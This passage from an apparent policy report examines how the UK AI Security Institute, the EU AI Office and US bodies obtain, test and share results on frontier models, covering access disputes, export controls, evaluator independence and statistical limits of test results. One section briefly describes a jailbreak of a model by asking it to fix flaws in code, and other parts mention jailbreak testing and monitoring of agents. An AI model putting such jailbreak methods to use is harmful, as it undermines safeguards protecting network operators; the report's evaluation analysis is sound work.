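Only the Canadian partnership mentions a channel for sensitive reports. Australia may already receive such reports without a new agreement through the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. No EU member state belongs to the Five Eyes, so the AI Office could not count on receiving information shared through it.

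The partners also differ in what they can offer. Australia's institute was still being set up when the two governments signed, according to the *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Britain will therefore probably share more knowledge than it gains at first.

The text of a similar agreement shows how loosely these arrangements bind governments. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the two sides 30 days to name the officials responsible and 180 days to write a workplan. Each side pays its own costs, and either can leave with six months' notice. The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations. It also does not authorise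 sharing classified information, so Canada would need another basis for giving Australia the details of a classified test.

Britain has also agreed with Germany to share best practice on evaluation and align research priorities. According to the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the cooperation reflects Germany's EU membership and the AI Office's powers under the AI Act. The agreement therefore leaves enforcement to the EU.

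#### The AI Office's own arrangements

The AI Office's most concrete arrangement is with Singapore. In November 2024, the Commission and Singapore signed an administrative arrangement that covers joint tests of general-purpose models, shared tools and benchmarks, standards, and research (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, 2024). At a later meeting, they reaffirmed their "willingness to implement" it and said they would continue to explore exchanges on evaluating language models (the ministry's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting of the European Union*). This wording suggests much of the practical work had yet to begin.

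The EU and Canada have announced only an intention to deepen contact between the AI Office and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), which sets out this plan, also mentions more detailed cooperation as a possibility. Thurnherr and colleagues note that by March 2025 the Office had mainly held "technical dialogues" with the American institute, apart from meetings of the International Network.

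The AI Office and UK AISI do not appear to have a public, formal agreement, although Thurnherr and colleagues suggested one in 2025. But the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes them as the bodies through which the EU and Britain collaborate on AI safety, and mentions shared work on measuring what advanced models can do. They may well exchange useful information informally, but outsiders can't tell how much, or whether it concerns particular models.

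On 29 September 2026, at a conference in Brussels, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am. She said the EU would keep applying its own rules while it sought an international agreement on AI safety, despite American opposition. A week earlier, the EU had backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to oversee AI safety. Axios (2026) reports that earlier in September she had said the EU was working on a framework for testing models before deployment and discussing the subject with its G7 partners.

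### Would anyone have to share a result?

None of these agreements, as published or announced, commits a government to share its findings on a named model, requires one side to accept the other's tests in place of its own, or settles who will test which models. Governments have mostly agreed to learn from each other, which makes their testers better but does not by itself remove the need for any test.

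Institutes can cooperate more than they agreed to in writing. Under their 2024 agreement, the British and American institutes intended to jointly test at least one publicly accessible model. Later that year, they tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. UK AISI also shares some findings with its foreign counterparts. Governments may therefore share results even when they haven't committed to doing so.

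There are also good reasons to limit what UK AISI promises to share. Like the German institute, it could lose companies' trust if it had to pass on every finding. Any commitment would probably need exceptions for trade secrets and classified information, and those exceptions could cover many of the most useful results.

But informal sharing depends on goodwill and may fail when a finding is awkward. Suppose UK AISI found a serious weakness in a model from a company whose investment the British government hoped to attract. Ministers could decide to give the company more time and tell nobody else. If the UK had already committed to sharing such findings, they would at least have to explain why they had not told the AI Office.

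*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) gives the UK and US institutes a reason to share information even though they are better placed than others. Because their countries have frontier AI companies, these institutes have more direct access to important information, and other countries may expect them to do more to prevent harm. Openness would build trust that they might need later if the risks grew. The AI Office can demand information from companies, and if it could lawfully share some of what it learned in return, UK AISI would have a stronger reason to promise its own findings.

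## Who gets to test a model first, and on whose terms

Governments can share test results only if a developer has let at least one of them test the model. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's strongest model under a voluntary agreement, months before any EU body got access to the Mythos line. But in September the White House reportedly asked American companies to hold new models back from the institute. An American official defended the request by saying that the developer's home government should test first.

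### The case for the home government

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners abroad. The official's main reason was that "they're American companies," according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The official added that this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

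The argument makes most sense for hacking. A model that finds security flaws in widely used software gives whoever has it first a head start, and the US government would like to use that time to repair its own networks. Each additional tester also adds a place from which someone could steal the model or leak its findings. In May 2026 Politico asked the Commission what safeguards it was preparing in case EU bodies got access to such models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder.

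However, AI companies may be a weaker point in security than foreign testers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, has warned that the companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, as Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

American officials also object to foreign rules. Under the mandate that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025, CAISI is supposed to represent US interests abroad and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which sets out the mandate, also makes CAISI the industry's main contact in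 government for testing. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it assesses both American and adversaries' AI systems.

An official who took the mandate seriously could easily regard a Commission order for access to an American model as the kind of foreign regulation CAISI should resist, although the mandate doesn't mention the EU or claim that American testers must come first. President Trump has gone further and dismissed any suggestion of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

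#### What going first costs the others

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 allows American testers a head start of up to 30 days. Suppose a company finishes a model six weeks before launch. If American testers use the full 30 days and British testers have to wait, the British have

42 − 30 = 12 days

before the launch. If both start at once, both have 42. American officials could still ask for a few days' lead to fix urgent problems, which would cost their partners much less than a full review.

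The home government may also miss dangers that mainly affect other countries, and its testers have to be good enough for others to rely on. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April its new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics worry that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

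CAISI's mandate to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation creates a further problem for allies. If its scientists found that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could use the finding as grounds to act against the model. An ally could therefore trust the scientists completely and still doubt that the US government would share the finding.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber

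When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations. Most were American companies in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security holes, whose members included Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorgan. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, the British government was the only body outside the US known to have access, because UK AISI had evaluated the model before launch. The evaluation also raised the institute's standing abroad. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

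In May OpenAI approached the EU and offered European companies, governments and EU bodies access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that it had just released to a limited group of vetted teams. OpenAI named the AI Office among the intended users, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) va oferi UE acces la noul model GPT-5.5-Cyber*. Regnier welcomed the offer but said the EU had not yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or another part of the Commission would get the model.

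By early June OpenAI was opening a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to EU institutions, including the AI Office, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026). There is no public sign that the Office used the preview to evaluate the model. The preview was mainly meant to help defenders find weaknesses in their own networks. An evaluator would also want to know how the model behaves with its safeguards off, which defenders don't need to know for that work.

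The Commission's talks with Anthropic went more slowly. By mid-May the two sides had met four or five times, and Regnier would not speculate about access. He avoided the question when a Bloomberg journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic refused anything at that stage.

In late May, after lobbying by the EU, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. The two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the offer to the Financial Times and said the terms were still open. People familiar with the talks told the newspaper that one issue was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model. The EU therefore had its own security concerns, because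 testing a model on sensitive networks may reveal their weaknesses to the company hosting the model.

### The June cut-off

On 12 June 2026, during those talks, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including foreign employees of Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

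A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had issued the order. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards.

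Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5. The method was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which could reveal security holes. Amazon researchers had found the jailbreak, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the problem minor and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

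Anthropic said it had spent thousands of hours before the release testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and others (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Early testing by the home government did not prevent a crisis after launch, and helping with the tests did not protect foreign partners. By Anthropic's account, the US order made no exception for them, so it would have covered UK AISI's scientists as well as ENISA's.

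The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Trump's executive order had ruled out mandatory approval ten days before the cut-off, but export controls still let the government keep a model off the market until officials were satisfied.

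Foreign institutions still had no certainty about access to Mythos. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews noted that this was three months after selected partners got the model. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra around the same time. By then Anthropic had launched a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the Commission's spokesman said ENISA would not receive.

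### Britain loses and regains access

UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had the model. He also wrote that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

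De Zoete's letter establishes what happened to Mythos 5.1 but not why. British officials had told the Financial Times that the episode pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Politico offered another explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before an American review.

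CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The request is therefore well supported, but nobody involved has described it on the record.

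The American official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to check. UK AISI tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra before their release, which is consistent with the claim only if American testers had seen both models first.

The length of the interruption is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and The Telegraph's report on 11 October that the White House had relented. If the interruption began when Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September, it lasted 40 days.

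Butcher reports that The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. On 12 October, Narayan announced the tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models, not all of which he named. But Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the test of a Google model does not prove that those two companies had resumed sharing. Narayan also warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

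UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, provide better evidence about OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

The results also show why a delay of a few weeks matters. UK AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that was its hardest cyber test so far. The first time the institute used the network, GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences immediately. If UK AISI had received the model 40 days later, that warning would probably have come well after the public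 launch.

The table compares British and EU access to the main models, and shows who has confirmed it.

| Model | UK AISI | EU bodies | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested before launch | No access in the first weeks; offer to ENISA in late May | UK AISI; an ENISA spokesperson for the offer |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release | ENISA testing Mythos 5 by 10 September | Anthropic for UK AISI; the Commission for ENISA |
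| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | ENISA testing by September | UK AISI's director; press reports for ENISA |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access at launch | No access for ENISA | UK AISI's director; the Commission |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing by 12 October | Nothing public | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested before release | Nothing public | OpenAI |

### Trust against legal power

These episodes partly support the case for voluntary access, because UK AISI tested several of the strongest models before release, while ENISA had to wait months for Mythos 5.

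But good relations with a company were not enough in September. UK AISI and Anthropic were still in daily contact, according to de Zoete. If Politico's account is right, the obstacle was the US government. British ministers had to win the access back in Washington. They may have succeeded partly because Britain is such a close American ally, an advantage that not every country with a safety institute has.

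The EU's legal powers have no comparable record. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so it could not demand access to Mythos Preview in the spring or Mythos 5 in June. Those months don't show that the powers are ineffective, because the Commission had to bargain for access as a safety institute would, with less technical experience to offer.

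ENISA got Mythos 5 only 39 days after the Commission's powers began. Anthropic may have become more willing to share the model because the Commission could now act against it, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the offer to ENISA dated from May, before the powers began. The easing of American controls is at least as likely an explanation.

Legal power could improve the terms of access even when it does not bring access sooner. ENISA had to negotiate what it could do with Mythos 5, and UK AISI's agreements leave those decisions to the developer. In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission would set the terms itself and could demand far more access than an ordinary user gets.

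### If a provider refuses the Commission

The Commission could order an American company that sells a model in the EU to give access for an evaluation, and the White House could ask the company not to. If this is only a request, as it reportedly was in September, the company can legally obey the Commission. It would have to weigh a fine for refusing against the anger of its own government, which is also a regulator and may be a customer, and some companies might prefer the fine.

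The Commission could meanwhile test the model through the interface that customers use. It would learn less than with the weights, but the company could hardly stop every evaluator from buying access while still selling the model in Europe.

A binding American order would be harder to deal with. One like June's, which cut off all foreign nationals, would also cut off European customers. The Commission could probably still ask about the period when the model was on sale, but it would have little left to restrict.

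The sharpest conflict would arise if the US allowed sales to Europeans but banned foreign officials from seeing the weights or a version without safeguards. The company could not then obey both the US and the EU. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access, though the fine must be proportionate. The company would argue that its own government had forbidden it to give access. The Commission could reply that the company had chosen to sell the model in the EU knowing that it might have to let the Commission inspect it.

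One possible solution would be for the Commission to appoint American experts to test the model in the United States, so that no foreign national would need to handle it. The Commission would then be asking for a report rather than the model itself. The US government might still stop the experts from sending their detailed findings to Brussels, and CAISI might resist the arrangement as foreign regulation.

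The Commission could also restrict the model or order the company to withdraw it. That would stop Europeans from using a model the Commission had been unable to check, but it would take a useful product away from European businesses and, for a cyber model, from people defending European networks. The threat would be more credible if customers could switch to another good model, and weaker against a company already thinking of leaving the EU market.

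#### A model that never reaches the EU market

A company can keep a model out of the Commission's reach without refusing an order. The AI Act's duties apply only if a provider places its model on the EU market, and the Act gives the Commission no power to make a company do so. Anthropic, for example, initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Europeans could still be harmed if somebody stole the model or used it to attack them, and they would have to defend themselves without it.

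The Commission might be able to assess Mythos 5 indirectly through Fable 5, a related model on sale in Europe. The two share an underlying model, so the Commission could argue that Anthropic brought that model under the Act by selling Fable 5 in Europe. If one of the legal grounds applied, it could then evaluate Fable 5 and demand a version without safeguards, which might reveal much of what Mythos 5 could do. The argument would be weaker for Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic had changed the underlying model substantially.

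Without such a link, the Commission would have to persuade the company to give it access voluntarily, and perhaps persuade the White House too. It would be in much the same position as UK AISI in September, but without Britain's intelligence ties to the United States.

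## Whether one body's test results can serve another

If the Commission can't get a model in time, it might use the results of someone who has already tested it. The AI Office could learn from those results without any formal steps. But to fine a provider, the Commission needs evidence that it can lawfully hold, show to the company and defend in court.

### Who may test for the Commission

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts, who must meet the criteria that Article 68 sets for the scientific panel. These include expertise in AI and independence from every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Neither article limits these appointments to private bodies or Europeans, so the Commission could in principle appoint a safety institute.

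The harder criterion for an institute is independence. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts between the expert and the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

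The words "any other provider" affect institutes that test by agreement with companies. For example, UK AISI's agreement with Microsoft dates from May, so if the Commission had wanted UK AISI to evaluate a Meta model in December 2026, it would have had to consider that agreement even though Microsoft had no part in the evaluation.

Such a tie does not automatically disqualify an expert. The Commission could decide that a testing agreement doesn't threaten independence if the company pays the institute nothing. It might also find that the agreement is not a contract, since governments often sign non-binding memoranda. But UK AISI works with most of the leading developers, so the question would come up almost every time. An institute with no agreements would meet the independence requirement more easily, but it would probably have less experience with the most advanced models.

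State ownership could also cause problems. Two of INESIA's members, Inria and LNE, are French public bodies, and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has invested in Mistral. If INESIA evaluated a model from one of Mistral's American rivals, that company could argue that the evaluator and Mistral partly share an owner.

The regulation allows a provider to submit such objections, but the Commission may dismiss the expert over them only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It can also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information, or whose changed circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence.

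The Commission can find experts through a public call or the EU's procurement procedures, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It may also use a call to set up a standing list and later pick experts from it without a new selection. In an emergency, an institute already on the list could start much sooner than one that still had to apply.

Some institutes might not want to serve as appointed experts. UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill, and in that role it could end up gathering evidence for a fine against a company whose next model it hopes to test.

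### Using a result without appointing the institute

These rules govern who may test for the Commission, but they don't stop it from reading other bodies' results. In *Dalmine*, a 2007 cartel case, the EU's Court of Justice held that reliability is the only relevant criterion when courts assess evidence. If the courts took the same approach under the AI Act, the Commission could cite a UK AISI report alongside its own findings. It would still have to show that the report was reliable, which would be difficult without the underlying data.

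An institute's result could more easily serve as background evidence. It might lead the AI Office to request information or investigate a systemic risk. The text of the Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, adds another route. When signatories list the risks that their models could pose, they must take into account relevant information from the International Network if the AI Office has endorsed the Network for this purpose. A public warning from the Network could then affect what providers have to assess, even though the Network has no legal powers.

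### An institute as the provider's external evaluator

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also asks providers to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own testers. These can be any natural or legal person who does not depend on the provider financially, operationally or in management, and whose conclusions the provider does not control. The definition does not exclude government bodies, so a safety institute can serve as one. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so one of its members might have to act in its place.

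The evaluator must know the risk in question, have experience evaluating models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. UK AISI would probably meet these conditions easily.

However, a test that UK AISI runs before a release would not automatically satisfy the Code. External evaluations have to meet the same standards as the provider's own, and testers need enough access, information, time and computing power. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. If British testers got a model only 12 calendar days before launch because American testers had gone first, they would have at most ten business days.

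The evaluation also has to cover the systemic risk being assessed. UK AISI's cyber results would not count as an external evaluation of harmful manipulation, so a company might need several evaluators.

Evaluators' access to models could cause disputes. The Code gives them access only "as appropriate" to a model's internal calculations, its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and a version with the fewest safeguards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) criticise the Code for not specifying what appropriate access means in practice. They write that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their evaluations less rigorous.

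A provider can do without an external evaluator in two cases. The first is that its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. The second is that the provider looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If more institutes offered their services, providers would find it harder to use the second exemption.

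The table compares the three roles an institute could play.

| Role | Who chooses the institute | Source of access | Main use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed expert | The Commission | Binding Commission decision | Evidence for enforcement |
| External evaluator under the Code | The provider | The provider's commitments under the Code | Part of the provider's case that the risk is acceptable |
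| Source of background evidence | Nobody | The institute's own agreements, or open weights | A reason to ask questions or run a test |

One test is most likely to serve two purposes if UK AISI acts as a provider's external evaluator. UK AISI could use the results to advise the British government on a model, and the provider could use the same results to meet its commitments in the EU. But British taxpayers would then be paying for part of a company's compliance work.

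### Who may pass results on

An institute that tests a model under an agreement with its developer may have promised to keep some of what it learns secret. Most of these agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they allow an institute to send its findings to a foreign regulator. The simplest solution would be for the developer to consent to such sharing before the test begins.

Under the Code, companies must pass external evaluators' reports to the AI Office only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. A company and an institute could therefore agree in advance to keep a report from the AI Office.

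The Office would still receive evaluation results from the provider. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the provider must report all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider may redact the model report only where national security laws require it.

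The Commission could also ask the developer for UK AISI's findings, since the developer usually has a copy. If the Commission needed them to check compliance, it could demand them through a request for information under Article 91, without any action by the British government. This would be less likely to work with CAISI's classified tests, because American secrecy law could forbid the developer to answer.

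#### Sending results out of the EU

Sharing in the other direction is also difficult. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and classified information. Under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, EU officials also have a duty of professional secrecy that covers information about companies, even after they leave their jobs.

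The procedural regulation applies both sets of rules to appointed experts. If a UK AISI scientist tested a model for the Commission and found that it could disable power stations, she could not freely brief British ministers, so her own government might not be able to use the result.

Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU under an arrangement that protects it adequately. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, so this may not cover them. If Britain created the AI regulator that the select committee wants, the AI Office might be able to share more with that regulator than with the institute that did the testing.

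The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions, because it would receive unique information from providers. They also urged it to respect trade secrets and consider security risks. Before sharing this information, the Office may need each company's permission or may have to remove details that identify a model.

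### Could a provider contest a foreign institute's evidence?

If the Commission wants to fine a company partly because of a UK AISI report, the company can ask for every document mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings once it receives them. The Commission can black out business secrets and other confidential information. The company can also submit its own evidence, such as a rival test.

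A company might find it hard to contest a redacted report. If UK AISI removed the test questions so that the company couldn't train its next model on them, the company could not check whether the questions were fair.

The European Commission's regulation deals with this by letting a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the full file. The company chooses them, but they can't be its employees or show it the restricted documents. If they join the company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the file. This should protect UK AISI's tests fairly well, although experts could still remember test questions after losing access.

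In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts. To do so, it must decide that the harm to whoever supplied the document outweighs the document's importance for the company's defence. Withholding a document would be harder to justify the more the Commission relied on it.

The regulation also excludes confidential information and internal documents of "competent authorities" from the file that companies can see. It does not specify whether a foreign safety institute is such an authority. Even if it is, the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement, so UK AISI could not be certain that everything it sent to the Commission would stay confidential. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings also agrees to let the Commission grant access to them.

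A provider could therefore normally see and challenge a foreign institute's evidence, at least through its outside experts. An institute that cannot accept this should not offer its report as evidence for a fine, though it could still warn the Commission.

If the warning rested on classified findings, the Commission could design an unclassified test of similar skills. The Code already accepts such substitutes as a method of evaluation. The Commission could then show the company the result of that test and leave the classified findings out of the case.

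### What the joint tests found

Even if one government can lawfully share a test result with another, the second may not be able to compare it with its own results. The International Network has run joint testing exercises to find out why results differ.

In the November 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it made up facts when it was supposed to use a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

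For the next exercise, in 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The teams used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. People and a language model both graded the answers, and they did not always agree. Two institutes could therefore report different results for the same answers if one used human graders and the other used a model.

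Only two of the ten languages, English and French, are among the EU's 24 official languages. Even an exact repeat of that exercise would not show the AI Office whether a model's safeguards hold in Polish or Greek.

The Network moved on to testing agents later in 2025. Singapore's institute led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and UK AISI led the cyber tests. The teams mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests rather than rank the models. Agent tests are harder to repeat exactly than question sets because evaluators have more choices to make, such as which tools to provide and how many steps to allow.

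#### What the Network agrees on

In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also want evaluators to estimate the uncertainty of their results and consider different languages and cultures. But they do not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, which matters for the common template Christoph proposed.

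The Network completed its first guidance on best practice in 2026, which is not binding. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, bring out a model's abilities and keep evaluations comparable. For example, two teams should know whether they used the same settings to produce the answers and the same criteria to score them.

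Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for details that could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. Evaluators might withhold cyber tasks, questions about biological weapons or the wording of a jailbreak. These exceptions are reasonable, but they will make the results about the worst dangers the hardest for other governments to check.

INESIA recommends that evaluators with limited resources first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change it. This is sensible advice for a single body, but it could make results harder to share. UK AISI might stop testing once it knew enough to tell companies to install security updates, while the AI Office would need more evidence before it ordered a company to withdraw a model.

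### Ten attempts can't settle which version is better

The April version of Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the May version in 6 of 10, but chance could explain the difference.

The Wilson method gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

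For the April version, p is 0.3 and n is 10:

(0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384 ≈ 11% to 60%

For the May version, p is 0.6:

(0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384 ≈ 31% to 83%

The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both versions could have the same true success rate. If that rate were 45%, for example, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these scores can't establish it.

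The same problem arises when two institutions test the same version of a model. If UK AISI recorded 3 successes and the AI Office 6, both could have tested correctly, but a company facing a fine could present the difference as proof that the tests were unreliable.

More attempts would help, but they are expensive. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, they would need as many as

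2 × 42 × 100 million = 8.4 billion tokens

UK AISI and the AI Office have a strong practical reason to share raw results. If they used the same model version, network and settings, they could combine their test attempts and get a narrower uncertainty interval than either could alone. If they used different settings, the combined estimate might be precise but not measure what they wanted to measure.

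### Would common qualifications help?

Governments might repeat fewer tests if they trusted the same evaluators. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The feedback described there was mostly positive, though participants suggested changes to the scoring system, including the criteria for financial and management independence.

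Financial independence is difficult to judge because a provider may pay its evaluator. A firm that earns 5% of its income from OpenAI could afford to lose the contract, while one that earns 80% might hesitate to publish bad news. Government institutes don't need the money, but they need access to the next model, which a company can also withhold. A fair score would have to consider both pressures.

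The system would also not determine whom the Commission itself may appoint. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the July workshop would not cover the requirements for experts under Article 92. A good score might make an evaluator look credible, but the Commission would still have to check the evaluator's contracts with providers. An evaluator with a good score might even do worse on that check, because providers would have hired it more often.

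Christoph would base the minimum conditions for outside evaluators on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If the EU, Britain and Canada all recognised such a standard, a provider could hire one evaluator and send the report to all three. None would have to accept another government's institute as its superior, which might make the arrangement easier to agree on.

#### Evaluators inside the company

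The AI Office will hold an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, asks what access evaluators should get, how long they should stay and what they may publish. It also asks whether embedded evaluators need extra qualifications, and who could grade them.

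*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the London research organisation GovAI, argues that embedded evaluators can examine risks that depend on how a company uses its models internally. It recommends that companies start now with assessments of how they monitor their agents, what they permit the agents to do and whether their models behave as intended. It also calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns. The heads of several leading AI companies have already promised to host such evaluators.

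Embedded evaluation could serve several governments particularly well. A company can't give a dozen foreign teams employee-like access without creating a serious security risk, but it could host one trusted team that sent its reports to Brussels, London and Washington at the same time. The AI Office might also learn from these reports about models still in development, which it has no clear power to examine.

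Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may lose some of their independence. In its call, the AI Office mentions rotating individual evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods, presumably to limit this problem. It also asks how to assess the record of people whose earlier work is confidential, which would matter for anyone who had worked on classified tests at CAISI or UK AISI.

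Shared qualifications for testers would show that governments can trust the people who ran a test. But those people might still have tested a different version from the one sold in Europe or run too few attempts, and they would still need permission to share the result. A government could also exclude qualified foreigners from a team, as the American order of June 2026 would have done. Europeans would then depend on what an all-American team was allowed to report.

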